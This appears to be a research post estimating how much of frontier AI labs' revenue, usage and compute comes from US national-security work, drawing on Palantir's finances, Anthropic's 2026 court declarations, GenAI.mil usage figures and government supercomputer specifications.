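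Not all of Palantir's government revenue comes from national-security work, since its customers include the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health. In procurement records, Toh and Ayoub found $903 million of defence revenue for Palantir in the 2025 fiscal year, about a fifth of its total sales. That figure may omit classified contracts, so the national-security share of Palantir's revenue is probably between 20% and 54%. OpenAI's documented share is 0.011%.

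Palantir also treats contract ceilings cautiously. At the end of 2025, it valued its remaining government contracts at $4.4 billion. That figure excluded another $12.3 billion in IDIQ contracts because their funding was not yet determined or guaranteed.

Some of Palantir's new government business may be harder to trace. In a $244 million memo in August 2026, the Pentagon bypassed the usual process for justifying a purchase without competition and encouraged agencies to find ways to work with the company (Wakeman (2026), in *Palantir’s no-bid pipeline just got bigger*).

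### An estimate of indirect revenue

Multiplying three quantities gives a rough estimate:

indirect revenue = contractor's government revenue × part earned from work that uses frontier models × part of that revenue paid to labs

Palantir's annual defence revenue lies between $0.9 billion, the figure in procurement records, and $4.6 billion, its latest quarterly government revenue scaled up to a year. The share that comes from work using language models is unknown. Palantir sold data software to governments long before it began offering its language-model platform in 2023, so 20% to 80% seems a fair range.

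Palantir's costs put an upper limit on the third quantity. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports that it spent $216 million, or 13% of revenue, to deliver $1.633 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026. That money also covered staff, subcontractors, hardware and cloud hosting, so 13% is a generous maximum for payments to labs, although work that relies heavily on AI could cost more than average. The minimum is 0.5%, to allow for open models and for agencies that pay the cloud company themselves.

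The table applies the same method to the other routes. The "Other AI contractors" row uses the Brookings obligations of $2.8 billion a year. The cloud row's lower figure, $0.3 billion a year, is the average spending under the military's contract. Its upper figure, $2.3 billion, adds $2 billion a year by assuming that intelligence agencies spend another $30 billion over 15 years. The upper figure for specialist firms is Chaillan's $2 billion. The percentages in these three rows are assumptions. The highest payment rate for cloud companies is 100% because Anthropic books these sales at full price.

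| Route | Government money per year | Part using frontier models | Part of that paid to labs | Labs' indirect revenue per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | $0.9–4.6 billion | 20–80% | 0.5–13% | $0.9–480 million |
| Other AI contractors | $2.8 billion | 5–50% | 0.5–13% | $0.7–180 million |
| Cloud companies | $0.3–2.3 billion | 1–10% | 50–100% | $1.5–230 million |
| Specialist firms | $0.5–2 billion | 10–50% | 5–30% | $2.5–300 million |
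| Total | | | | $6 million–1.2 billion |

The total is between 0.005% and 1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue. Some of the money would go to Google and xAI, which would lower the share for OpenAI and Anthropic.

For Palantir, the main unknown is the share of revenue it pays to labs. If Palantir disclosed that it pays them 2% of its revenue from government work that uses frontier models, the estimated range for those payments would narrow to between $4 million and $74 million. If it instead disclosed that exactly half of its government work uses frontier models, the range would still run from $2 million to $300 million. For cloud companies, the main unknown is how much of the bill is for models. In both cases, outsiders don't know how much the government's suppliers spend on model use.

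The top of the range is probably too high. It uses the highest value for every assumption, counts some of Palantir's contracts twice, and includes its civilian and foreign government customers. Palantir's cloud costs also suggest a lower number. In 2025 its spending on outside cloud hosting to serve customers rose by $94.6 million, about half of it presumably for governments. If Palantir buys models through cloud companies and records the fees as hosting, its model bill for government work can't have grown by much more than $50 million that year. Its revenue has roughly doubled since, so the bill may be larger now, but $480 million would still be surprising.

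These estimates could miss classified contracts and model fees that agencies pay through their own accounts. But contractors and cloud companies would have to pass $5.9 billion a year to the two labs for indirect sales to reach 5% of the labs' combined revenue. That is more than Palantir's annualised revenue from governments.

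## Anthropic's own figures for government revenue

Outside estimates of the labs' indirect revenue range from a few million dollars a year to more than a billion. Anthropic gave some figures of its own when it sued the US government in March 2026. Two of its executives told the court in sworn statements how much government-related business the company stood to lose.

The lawsuit followed a dispute over what the Pentagon could use Claude for. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had labelled the company a supply chain risk, a term for suppliers that could let an adversary sabotage military systems. To get an emergency order against these measures, Anthropic had to show they would cause harm that a later ruling couldn't repair. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, and its head of public-sector business, Thiyagu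 Ramasamy, therefore gave sales figures that companies usually keep private.

### What the executives told the court

According to Ramasamy's figures in the court declarations, as reported by WIRED, Anthropic had expected more than $500 million of recurring public-sector revenue in 2026, and the government's actions cut that by about $150 million. Anthropic told the court that before the dispute, its recurring public-sector revenue had quadrupled between December 2025 and the end of January 2026, and that it had expected this business to reach billions of dollars within five years.

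The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reprints much of Rao's declaration, which estimates losses across the whole company under two readings of the government's actions. If customers thought the government had banned Claude only from work for the Pentagon, hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk. The losses would be much larger if customers feared that any dealings with Anthropic would endanger their government contracts. Defence contractors were among the most likely to take this broader view, and Rao estimated that it could reduce revenue from such customers by 50% to 100%. After allowing for how likely each customer was to react this way, he put the total possible loss at "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026.

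### The share of Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic grew so quickly in 2026 that the government share of its revenue varies several-fold depending on which total is used. In early March its annualised revenue had just passed $19 billion, up from roughly $14 billion a few weeks earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). By the third quarter, annualised revenue was $68 billion. Calendar-year revenue will fall between the March and third-quarter figures. Anthropic recorded about $33 billion in the first nine months and will reach about $50 billion for the year if the fourth quarter only matches the third.

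The table takes "hundreds of millions" to mean $200 million to $900 million, and "multiple billions" to mean at least $2 billion.

| Estimate | Amount | Share of $19 billion (March, annualised) | Share of $50 billion (likely 2026 revenue) | Share of $68 billion (third quarter, annualised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-sector forecast | $500 million | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Public-sector forecast after the cut | $350 million | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
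| At risk if customers dropped Claude only for Pentagon work | $200–900 million | 1.1–4.7% | 0.4–1.8% | 0.3–1.3% |
| At risk if many customers dropped Claude altogether | $2 billion or more | 11% or more | 4% or more | 2.9% or more |

Both of the extreme figures in the first row compare amounts from different dates. The $500 million was a level that Anthropic expected to reach during 2026, while the $19 billion was its sales rate in March. The $500 million should be compared with Anthropic's own forecast of total sales for the same date, which was surely higher than $19 billion because the company had just doubled its sales rate in about two months. The 2.6% is therefore probably too high.

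The 0.7% share divides an old forecast of public-sector sales by a recent total for the whole company. If public-sector sales had kept pace with the rest of the company, they would have reached about $1.8 billion a year by the third quarter, and the share would still be 2.6%. If they reached only the reduced forecast, the share would be 0.5%.

The fourfold rise allows a rough estimate of the public-sector share of revenue before the dispute. If public-sector revenue at the end of January was still below the $500 million expected for the year, it was below $125 million in December, or less than 1.4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time. Such a large rise within weeks probably came from a few big contracts, so the annualised figure could also have fallen quickly if one of them ended.

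Rao also said that Anthropic's total revenue since it began selling commercially had exceeded $5 billion. This is compatible with an annualised $19 billion because most of the growth was so recent. Even at the low end of "multiple billions", the 2026 loss Rao warned of could approach half of the company's total revenue to that point.

### How much of this is national-security work

"Public sector" includes a lot of civilian work. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) names 17 agencies and the Executive Office of the President as defendants, including the Social Security Administration, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the National Endowment for the Arts. Of these 18 bodies, only the Department of Defense falls entirely within the narrow definition of national security. The list doesn't show how much each agency spent.

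The $150 million reduction does not measure how much the Pentagon was worth to Anthropic, because Trump's order also covered civilian agencies. If the whole reduction came from defence work, the Pentagon would account for up to 30% of the public-sector forecast.

Rao's lower estimate is a better guide to the national-security share. It covers Pentagon work, including work in which a contractor uses Claude, and excludes civilian agencies. The estimate of $200 million to $900 million is 0.4% to 1.8% of Anthropic's likely 2026 revenue. It also excludes the CIA and allied governments, and it is a forecast of sales at risk rather than a record of sales made. Even so, it is much more informative about Anthropic's defence business than the public contract records are.

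The Pentagon's recorded obligation to Anthropic under the 2025 agreement was $2 million, at most a hundredth of the revenue that Rao considered at risk. Sales through other companies probably explain much of the difference. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national-security users, through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Classified contracts and expected growth may account for the rest.

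If Rao's estimate was even roughly right, the $6 million a year at the bottom of the range for all labs' indirect revenue is far too low. The top, $1.2 billion, is still plausible.

Revenue became a worse measure of government use after the dispute began. On 5 March Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models to the Pentagon and the national-security community at nominal cost while they moved to other suppliers. In April it announced a new model, Mythos, and a project to use it for cyber defence. According to the court's order, Anthropic committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to national-security customers.

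### Sales that depend on the government's approval

The difference between hundreds of millions and multiple billions comes mostly from private customers that might have dropped Claude to protect their government business. Suppose an aircraft company uses Claude to design passenger jets and also sells fighters to the air force. Its payments for the passenger-jet work are not national-security revenue under any of the three definitions. But if the Pentagon persuaded it to stop using Claude altogether, Anthropic would lose that money too.

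Many companies were in a similar position. In February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* reported that the designation would make Pentagon suppliers certify that they did not use Claude in their work. Anthropic had recently said that eight of the ten biggest US companies were customers. The contract then under threat was worth up to $200 million, or 1.4% of Anthropic's $14 billion annual revenue, so most of the danger to the company came from outside the contract.

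Hegseth's announcement went further and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, this would stop Nvidia from selling chips to Anthropic. No revenue share would capture that risk, because Nvidia is a supplier rather than a customer, and Anthropic could have been vulnerable even with no government sales.

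More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it, according to the court's order. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competing model in non-defence work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic also told the court that three deals worth more than $180 million in total had collapsed shortly before signing. Even if all of that money had been due within a year, it would have been 0.9% of annualised revenue in March.

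Trade associations for government contractors also told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen. They had an interest in the case because they feared similar treatment, but they had less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate its losses. Rao's account of pressure from the Pentagon is second-hand. He said a major investor had told him that the department had contacted several of the investor's other companies about their use of Claude.

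The legal ban was much narrower than many customers feared. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer agreed that Hegseth's instruction to contractors had no legal effect of its own. He also agreed that the formal designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a national-security system. So some of the sales that Rao thought were at risk even under the narrower reading may have been legal.

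That should have reassured customers who worried only about breaking the law. It would have done less for a contractor afraid of annoying its biggest customer. Such a company might stop using Claude without being ordered to, particularly if a rival model was nearly as good.

A direct share of 1% or 2% therefore understates how much the government could harm Anthropic. On Rao's figures, the sales at risk from a broad reaction were at least twice the sales tied to Pentagon work, and possibly ten times as large or more. But the exposed sales don't belong in the national-security share, because any company that sells office software to defence contractors has some of the same exposure, even though most of its work is civilian.

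Fixed costs make a small loss of revenue more serious. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic must pay for the computing capacity it has committed to buy, while its customers can leave at any time. Its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, according to Mowshowitz, or about $1.8 billion of profit. Losing $2 billion of sales a year would reduce quarterly revenue by $500 million, or 3%, and would reduce adjusted profit by 27% if costs stayed the same. The adjusted figure leaves out some expenses, and Nolan reports that Anthropic made an operating loss for the quarter.

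### How far to trust the figures

In March, Anthropic had an obvious reason to make its losses look large, since it was asking a judge to act quickly. Invented facts are less likely because lying under oath is a crime. But a forecast of what "could" happen is hard to prove dishonest, and a range as wide as 50% to 100% leaves room for pessimism.

In August the judge repeated Rao's figures as losses that Anthropic "fears", but she did not decide how much the company would lose. She ruled largely in its favour because the government had unlawfully punished it for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the supply-chain law. None of those conclusions required her to determine the amount.

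Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more reassuring when he addressed customers in a statement on 5 March, four days before the lawsuit. He said that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. This is consistent with Rao's declaration, because Amodei was describing what the law required and Rao was estimating what nervous customers might do.

Anthropic filed its October prospectus for potential investors, so it had reason to play down its problems, but also to list every possible danger, because clear warnings help protect a company if investors later sue. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the February measures. Anthropic added that selling to government agencies carries extra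 risks, including a change in the government's view of the company.

The warning alone doesn't show that government sales are large. Companies, especially government contractors, routinely say that policy changes could hurt them, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes. Anthropic's S-1 also lists the Pentagon as a risk alongside human extinction and damage to Amodei's reputation, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

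The word "may" in the prospectus is weak evidence that Anthropic had not lost billions of dollars by October. Anthropic filed the prospectus eight months after the designation, when it would have known about any large loss of customers, and US regulators have penalised companies for describing a problem as hypothetical after it had already happened.

US accounting rules would not require a company with Anthropic's expected government revenue to disclose it. A listed company has to disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of its revenue, and the whole federal government counts as one customer. For Anthropic, that threshold was about $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, while half a year of government sales at the rate Ramasamy expected would be $250 million.

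### Revenue after the dispute began

Anthropic's revenue growth far exceeded any loss the dispute could have caused. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter growth at 45% over three months. Combined with the total for the first half, this implies revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue therefore more than doubled in the first full quarter after the designation.

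At the same time, the Pentagon was moving its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, and by mid-June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of them (Fortune, 2026). Any revenue Anthropic lost as a result was too small to show in its totals, which is consistent with a direct Pentagon share of no more than a few percent.

Rao's larger estimate is harder to test. He described what could happen if the government's measures remained in force, but the court suspended them on 26 March, less than four weeks after Trump's order. Revenue might also have grown even faster without the dispute. A loss of $2 billion would be about 4% of the likely total for 2026, and could easily go unnoticed when revenue is growing by several billion dollars a quarter.

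Large businesses as a group clearly did not abandon Claude. The best evidence is Quartz's report that the number of clients spending at least $1 million a year had more than doubled since February. Some defence contractors may still have left while other companies joined.

The dispute may also have attracted some consumers. Claude downloads rose 51% over the weekend when OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, according to Quartz, and paid subscriptions had already risen sharply during the standoff. But Quartz attributes most of the revenue growth to businesses, so new subscribers can't have offset a large loss of corporate sales.

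Rao's warning that a loss of investor confidence could leave Anthropic unable to pay for its next generation of models now looks too pessimistic. The company had raised more than $60 billion when he wrote. According to Mowshowitz, by late October, before it sold shares to the public, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributed this mainly to disappointing models, stronger competition and data retention problems, rather than to the Pentagon.

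## GenAI.mil and the share of users

Anthropic's court figures measure revenue rather than use. The best evidence of use comes from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for commercial chatbots. It launched on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini, and is available to roughly 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Hegseth told all of them to start immediately and to use AI "every single day" in a message reprinted by Joint Base San Antonio in Texas.

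The platform handles unclassified work, including sensitive material such as personnel records. Its models meet Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest cloud-security standard for unclassified data. By early February, every military service except one had made GenAI.mil its preferred AI system, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. It had also planned to add Claude, but its dispute with Anthropic ended that plan (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

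Most of the work is clerical, such as writing job descriptions, searching policy documents and drafting reports to Congress. All of it still counts as national-security work under the narrow definition. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon said they did not want to use the platform's models for combat, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

### What the user counts measure

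Officials have given many figures for GenAI.mil, and news reports often mix up people who have tried it once with people who use it daily.

| Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Before GenAI.mil | 80,000 | Pentagon staff using any generative AI |
| 9 February 2026 | More than 1 million | Unique users since launch |
| 23 April | More than 1.2 million | "Discrete users", apparently since launch |
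| 22 May | 1.3 million | Users, period not stated |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day", according to one official |
| 26 June | More than 1.6 million | People who have ever used it |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | Users, period not stated |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | People who have ever used it |
| 22 September | About 500,000 | People who use it almost every day |
| 24 September | More than 2 million | Users in one week |

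The 80,000 people in the first figure were AI users but not users of GenAI.mil, although the figure is often taken for the platform's user count at launch. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) describes it that way. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said only that there were 80,000 "AI users" in December. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes his deputy, James Mazol, who dated the same number to the start of the second Trump administration, almost a year earlier, when staff relied on "homebrew" models from military laboratories.

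Michael's claim about daily use is probably wrong. He said in June that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI every day, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). But that number falls between two counts of people who had ever logged in. *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), gave a count of just over a million in February. Two weeks after Michael spoke, CDAO (2026) reported that 1.6 million people "have used" the platform.

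The number of prompts is also inconsistent with Michael's claim. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) cites a post from his office that counted 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts by late May. That is about 44 prompts per user since launch, or about 350,000 a day across all users. If 1.5 million people had each sent one prompt a day, they would have reached 57 million in 38 days instead of five and a half months.

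Mazol's figure of half a million "power users" is more believable, though still a loose estimate. At the average prompt rate up to May, half a million daily users would have sent less than one prompt each per day. Either use grew a lot by September, or many of these people don't use GenAI.mil every day.

The latest figure, more than 2 million users in one week, is the hardest to explain. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes it to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's top AI officer. His claim came within two days of Mazol's statement that 1.7 million people had ever used the platform, and both can't be right if they count the same thing. Mazol may have been repeating an old number, since *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same one in July. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok may also have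 drawn in new people, or the weekly figure may count a person who tried two chatbots as two users.

Some reports count everyone eligible to use GenAI.mil as a user. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the platform in February as "used by 3 million" people, about three times the number of users the Pentagon reported that day. The number of users may never reach 3 million, because many of the department's staff are mechanics rather than office workers, as Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon science official, pointed out in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026).

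### The share of the world's AI users

Google's Gemini app alone has about a billion users, so GenAI.mil's 2 million weekly users are at most 0.2% of the world total. Its half a million power users are 0.05% of that billion, but their share of regular users is higher, because the billion includes many occasional users.

The share can't grow much. If all 3.5 million people Michael counts in the workforce used the platform, they would make up 0.35% of a billion users. Maven's 100,000 users would add little, since most presumably work for the Pentagon and are already counted. The share could be much larger only under the broad definition.

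### From users to tokens

Tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, show how much work the models do better than a count of users. The two shares are related:

share of tokens = share of users × (tokens per military user / tokens per user worldwide)

The Pentagon's public figures for GenAI.mil count prompts, documents and agent sessions but not tokens, so estimating token use requires assumptions. By late May, users had sent 57 million prompts, uploaded 6.9 million documents and run 870,000 agent sessions. If a prompt and its answer take 1,500 tokens, a document takes 15,000 (about 20 pages) and an agent session takes 100,000, the total is about 276 billion tokens, or 1.7 billion a day. On these assumptions, prompts and agent sessions used about the same number of tokens, although there were 65 times as many prompts.

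To estimate the world total, suppose a billion people each use 5,000 tokens a day in chat, or 5 trillion in total. Suppose also that 5 million people, mostly programmers, run agents for hours and use 10 million tokens a day each. They would add 50 trillion tokens a day, ten times the chat total. These agents use so many tokens because they reread code and their own earlier steps each time they act.

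| Case | GenAI.mil tokens per day | Share of 55 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Average up to May 2026 | 1.7 billion | 0.003% |
| 2 million people chatting at the assumed world rate | 10 billion | 0.02% |
| 100,000 people running agents for hours | 1 trillion | 1.8% |

The world figures are round numbers chosen for illustration, and a higher total would lower every share. The difference between the second and third rows matters more than the exact percentages. In the second row, the military's share of tokens is a tenth of its share of users. In the third, 0.01% of the world's users account for almost 2% of its tokens. A small share of users can therefore produce a much larger share of output if some of them have powerful agents.

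### Which agents GenAI.mil offers

Google added a tool called Agent Designer to the platform in March 2026. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the tool builds an assistant that can carry out several steps, draw on various data sources and work for a whole team. A Pentagon post quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) gives the examples of writing after-action reports and building apps to analyse financial data. Engadget's *Google to Provide Pentagon with Gemini-powered AI agents* also reports eight ready-made agents for jobs such as summarising meeting notes.

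Officials have given different figures for the number of agents. Glassman said in April that staff had built 100,000 in two weeks. Three weeks later, Stanley (2026) told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that the platform had "deployed over 60,000". These could both be true if many of the agents were drafts that nobody deployed. But by late June CDAO, which Stanley runs, was reporting "hundreds of thousands" deployed, which would mean the number had more than tripled in six weeks.

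People don't seem to have used most of these agents much. The 870,000 sessions average fewer than 15 per agent if there were 60,000 agents, and fewer than nine if there were 100,000. Some of the sessions presumably belonged to the ready-made agents, which would make the averages lower still.

Access to programming tools is less clear. Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reports that staff "vibe-code" their agents, meaning they describe what they want and the AI builds it. That is different from having an agent that can work on a large body of code for hours. The Department of War's launch notice for ChatGPT Mil, its version of ChatGPT, lists chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (saved assistants) as features and says more will follow. It mentions neither a programming agent nor an API, which lets other software use a model without a person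 typing. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* lists similar features for Grok: reasoning modes, workspaces, projects and reusable "playbooks".

GenAI.mil therefore looks like a chat service with some fairly simple automation, and its share of tokens is probably closer to the first two rows of the table than to the third. Military programmers may have stronger tools through other contracts. To match the third row, GenAI.mil would have to process about 600 times as many tokens a day as it averaged up to May, and computing capacity is already a concern. Stanley said in September, "We don't have the capacity", and called for models no larger than each task needs.

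### Why prices hide use

The $1 offers of 2025 are the extreme case of cheap government access. Under Anthropic's offer, which GSA announced in August, an agency of any size paid $1 for up to a year of Claude, with technical help included. The offer covered all three branches of government, but for the executive branch GSA named only civilian agencies and left other federal bodies to join later, so it is not evidence of what the Pentagon paid.

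Anthropic's announcement did not include a price for the second year. GSA had also added Claude to its main catalogue for federal buyers, so an agency that continued could have paid anything from another token fee to the full commercial rate. Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products came in February 2026, before any one-year deal could have expired. OpenAI had offered ChatGPT for the same token fee, and there is no clear public record of what its government customers pay now.

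The Pentagon's notice for ChatGPT Mil also gives no price. It calls the launch the "adoption phase" of a partnership that began in 2025, which suggests a link to OpenAI's $200 million agreement. If the $2 million obligated under that agreement paid for ChatGPT Mil, it would come to 67 cents for each of the 3 million eligible people.

Other ways of charging would give very different totals. At a hypothetical $20 per person per month, 2 million users would cost $480 million a year, or about 1% of OpenAI's annualised revenue. If the Pentagon instead paid $5 per million tokens, GenAI.mil's estimated average use up to May would cost about $3 million a year. The first bill is more than 150 times the second, mainly because most people with access to the platform use it very little.

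### The 203 days it took to add ChatGPT

OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil, but staff could not use it there until 31 August, 203 days later. In June, the company still expected it to be ready in "early July" (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). Grok took even longer, since xAI had signed its agreement around the time the platform launched in December.

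The Pentagon could not give its staff the public version of ChatGPT, because sensitive data has to stay in a separate environment. OpenAI says the Pentagon's version runs in an authorised government cloud and that the company does not use the data there to train its commercial models. A former defence official who had worked on tests of such systems told Nextgov/FCW that the approval process was "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, builds the environment. This involves finding computing capacity, tracking users and what each may see, compiling data for the model and anticipating what people will ask. The National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could break in or the model could get out.

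GenAI.mil gained its first million users in two months, less than a third of the 203 days it took to add ChatGPT. Approval and engineering therefore seem to limit a new supplier more than demand does. The 203 days may overstate how long security checks took, because public accounts don't separate them from engineering work or contract talks. A company already on the platform can add products faster. Google added its agent tool three months after the launch and a new Gemini model the following month, while ChatGPT was still waiting for approval.

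## Government computers and the share of compute

In September the Pentagon's AI chief said that GenAI.mil did not have enough computing capacity. The US government owns some of the fastest computers in the world, but most of them belong to the Department of Energy, and scientists use them mainly for simulations. Before calculating a national-security share of compute, an analyst has to decide which machines to count, because people use "government compute" for four different things:

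- **Machines the government owns.** The best known is El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which simulates nuclear weapons.
- **Commercial data centres reserved for government.** Amazon and Microsoft run separate cloud regions for secret and top-secret work.
- **Private data centres on government land.** In 2025 the Department of Energy picked four of its sites for AI data centres, and the Air Force offered land on five bases.
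- **Ordinary lab capacity that serves government requests.** The same chips may answer a student one second and a federal employee the next.

Only the first two give the government capacity it can count on. A company that leases land from the Air Force may use its chips entirely for commercial customers, and those chips would then add nothing to the national-security share. Ordinary lab capacity counts only for the fraction of time it is used for defence and intelligence requests, and the labs don't publish that fraction.

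### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

The usual conversion compares chips by how many 8-bit calculations they can do per second on paper. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses 1,979 teraflops for an H100, or 1,979 trillion calculations per second:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (8-bit speed of the chip / 1,979 teraflops)

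El Capitan has 44,544 AMD MI300A chips, which AMD rates at 1,961 teraflops each. Each chip is therefore equivalent to 0.99 of an H100, and the whole machine to about 44,100 H100s. OpenAI used about 1,743,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so El Capitan is about 2.5% of the size of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch's 90% range for OpenAI is 1.25 million to 2.19 million, which would put El Capitan between 2.0% and 3.5%.

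The 2.5% is only a comparison of size, because El Capitan is used mainly for weapons simulation, not OpenAI's work. Venado, a smaller machine at Los Alamos, can be counted toward OpenAI's compute because OpenAI agreed in 2025 to install a model on it. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. If it ran only OpenAI's model, it would account for 2,560 of 1,745,560 H100-equivalents, or 0.15% of OpenAI's compute. The real share is lower because scientists also use Venado for other work.

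Comparisons of computing power often mistakenly mix speeds measured at different levels of precision. Computers can do more calculations per second when each number has fewer digits. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, its new Lux supercomputer can reach 40 exaflops (40 million teraflops) with 4-bit numbers, 20 with 8-bit numbers and 0.317 with the 64-bit numbers that physicists use. Lux scored 0.221 exaflops on the 64-bit test used to rank supercomputers on the Top500 list.

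El Capitan has a theoretical peak of 87 exaflops with 8-bit numbers, more than four times that of Lux. The director of Oak Ridge nevertheless told Reuters in 2025 that Lux would have three times El Capitan's AI performance (SiliconANGLE, 2025). He was apparently comparing a theoretical peak for Lux with El Capitan's result on an AI benchmark, 16.7 exaflops.

Even a correct conversion is approximate, because chips with the same 8-bit speed can differ in memory and software. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training. It probably overstates how useful government machines are for AI, since their owners chose many of the chips for 64-bit scientific computing rather than for language models.

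### The largest US government systems

The table applies the formula to the largest government systems with a known chip count. The specifications of the older machines come from the laboratories and chip makers.

| System | Laboratory | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Argonne | 63,744 Intel Max 1550 | 54,000 | Running, open science |
| El Capitan | Livermore | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 44,100 | Running, classified |
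| Lux | Oak Ridge | 4,000 AMD MI355X | 10,100 | Running, half for paid use |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | 37,632 AMD MI250X | 7,300 | Running, open science |
| Tuolumne | Livermore | 4,608 AMD MI300A | 4,600 | Running, unclassified |
| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 Nvidia GH200 | 2,600 | Running, classified |
| Perlmutter | Berkeley | 7,168 Nvidia A100 | 2,300 | Running, open science |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 25,300 | Accounts conflict |
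| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin | About 850,000 | Planned |

The seven running machines total about 125,000 H100-equivalents. Only El Capitan, Tuolumne and Venado belong to the nuclear-weapons laboratories, and together they account for 51,300.

Lux is the first new supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme to combine the national laboratories' computers with AI. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers, Discovery and Lux* gave a target date of early 2026. The machine opened in November (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*).

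Lux also shows why ownership can be a poor guide to use. AMD helped pay for it, and the Genesis Mission gets only half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node here is a server with eight chips). That half equals 200 nodes running all year, or about 4,000 H100-equivalents. AMD will use some of the rest for its own testing and offer some to paying partners. Counting the whole machine as government compute would overstate the government's use of it by a factor of 2.5.

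It is unclear whether Equinox is running. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* promised delivery in 2026. NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century* reported in May that the machine was "being stood up now". But in June, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* described both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages".

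Solstice would be far larger than everything else in the table combined. The original plan was for 100,000 Blackwell chips, or about 253,000 H100-equivalents. The current plan is for the same number of Vera Rubin chips, each roughly 8.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit precision, which more than triples the total to about 850,000. Nvidia's Ian Buck gave the speed of the new version as 5,000 exaflops, which is 2.5 million times the H100's 8-bit speed. But 5,000 exaflops is 50 petaflops per chip, which is Rubin's 4-bit speed, so the 2.5 million figure isn't a like-for-like comparison.

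It is also uncertain whether the government will own Solstice. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, noted before the change of chips that it was unclear who was paying for the machine or where it would go. Argonne has since said that Solstice will be on its campus, as part of a public-private partnership. If Nvidia or Oracle owns the chips, Solstice will be a private data centre on government land, and the contract will determine how much of its computing goes to government work.

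Several other machines are due over the next two years. At Los Alamos, Mission will run classified weapons work and Vision will do open science. NVIDIA expected both to be operational in 2027, but the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) now puts full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Oak Ridge's next large machine, Discovery, should arrive in 2028. Discovery and Lux are part of a deal with AMD worth more than $1 billion, according to TechInformed's *US Department of Energy and AMD to deploy two AI supercomputers*.

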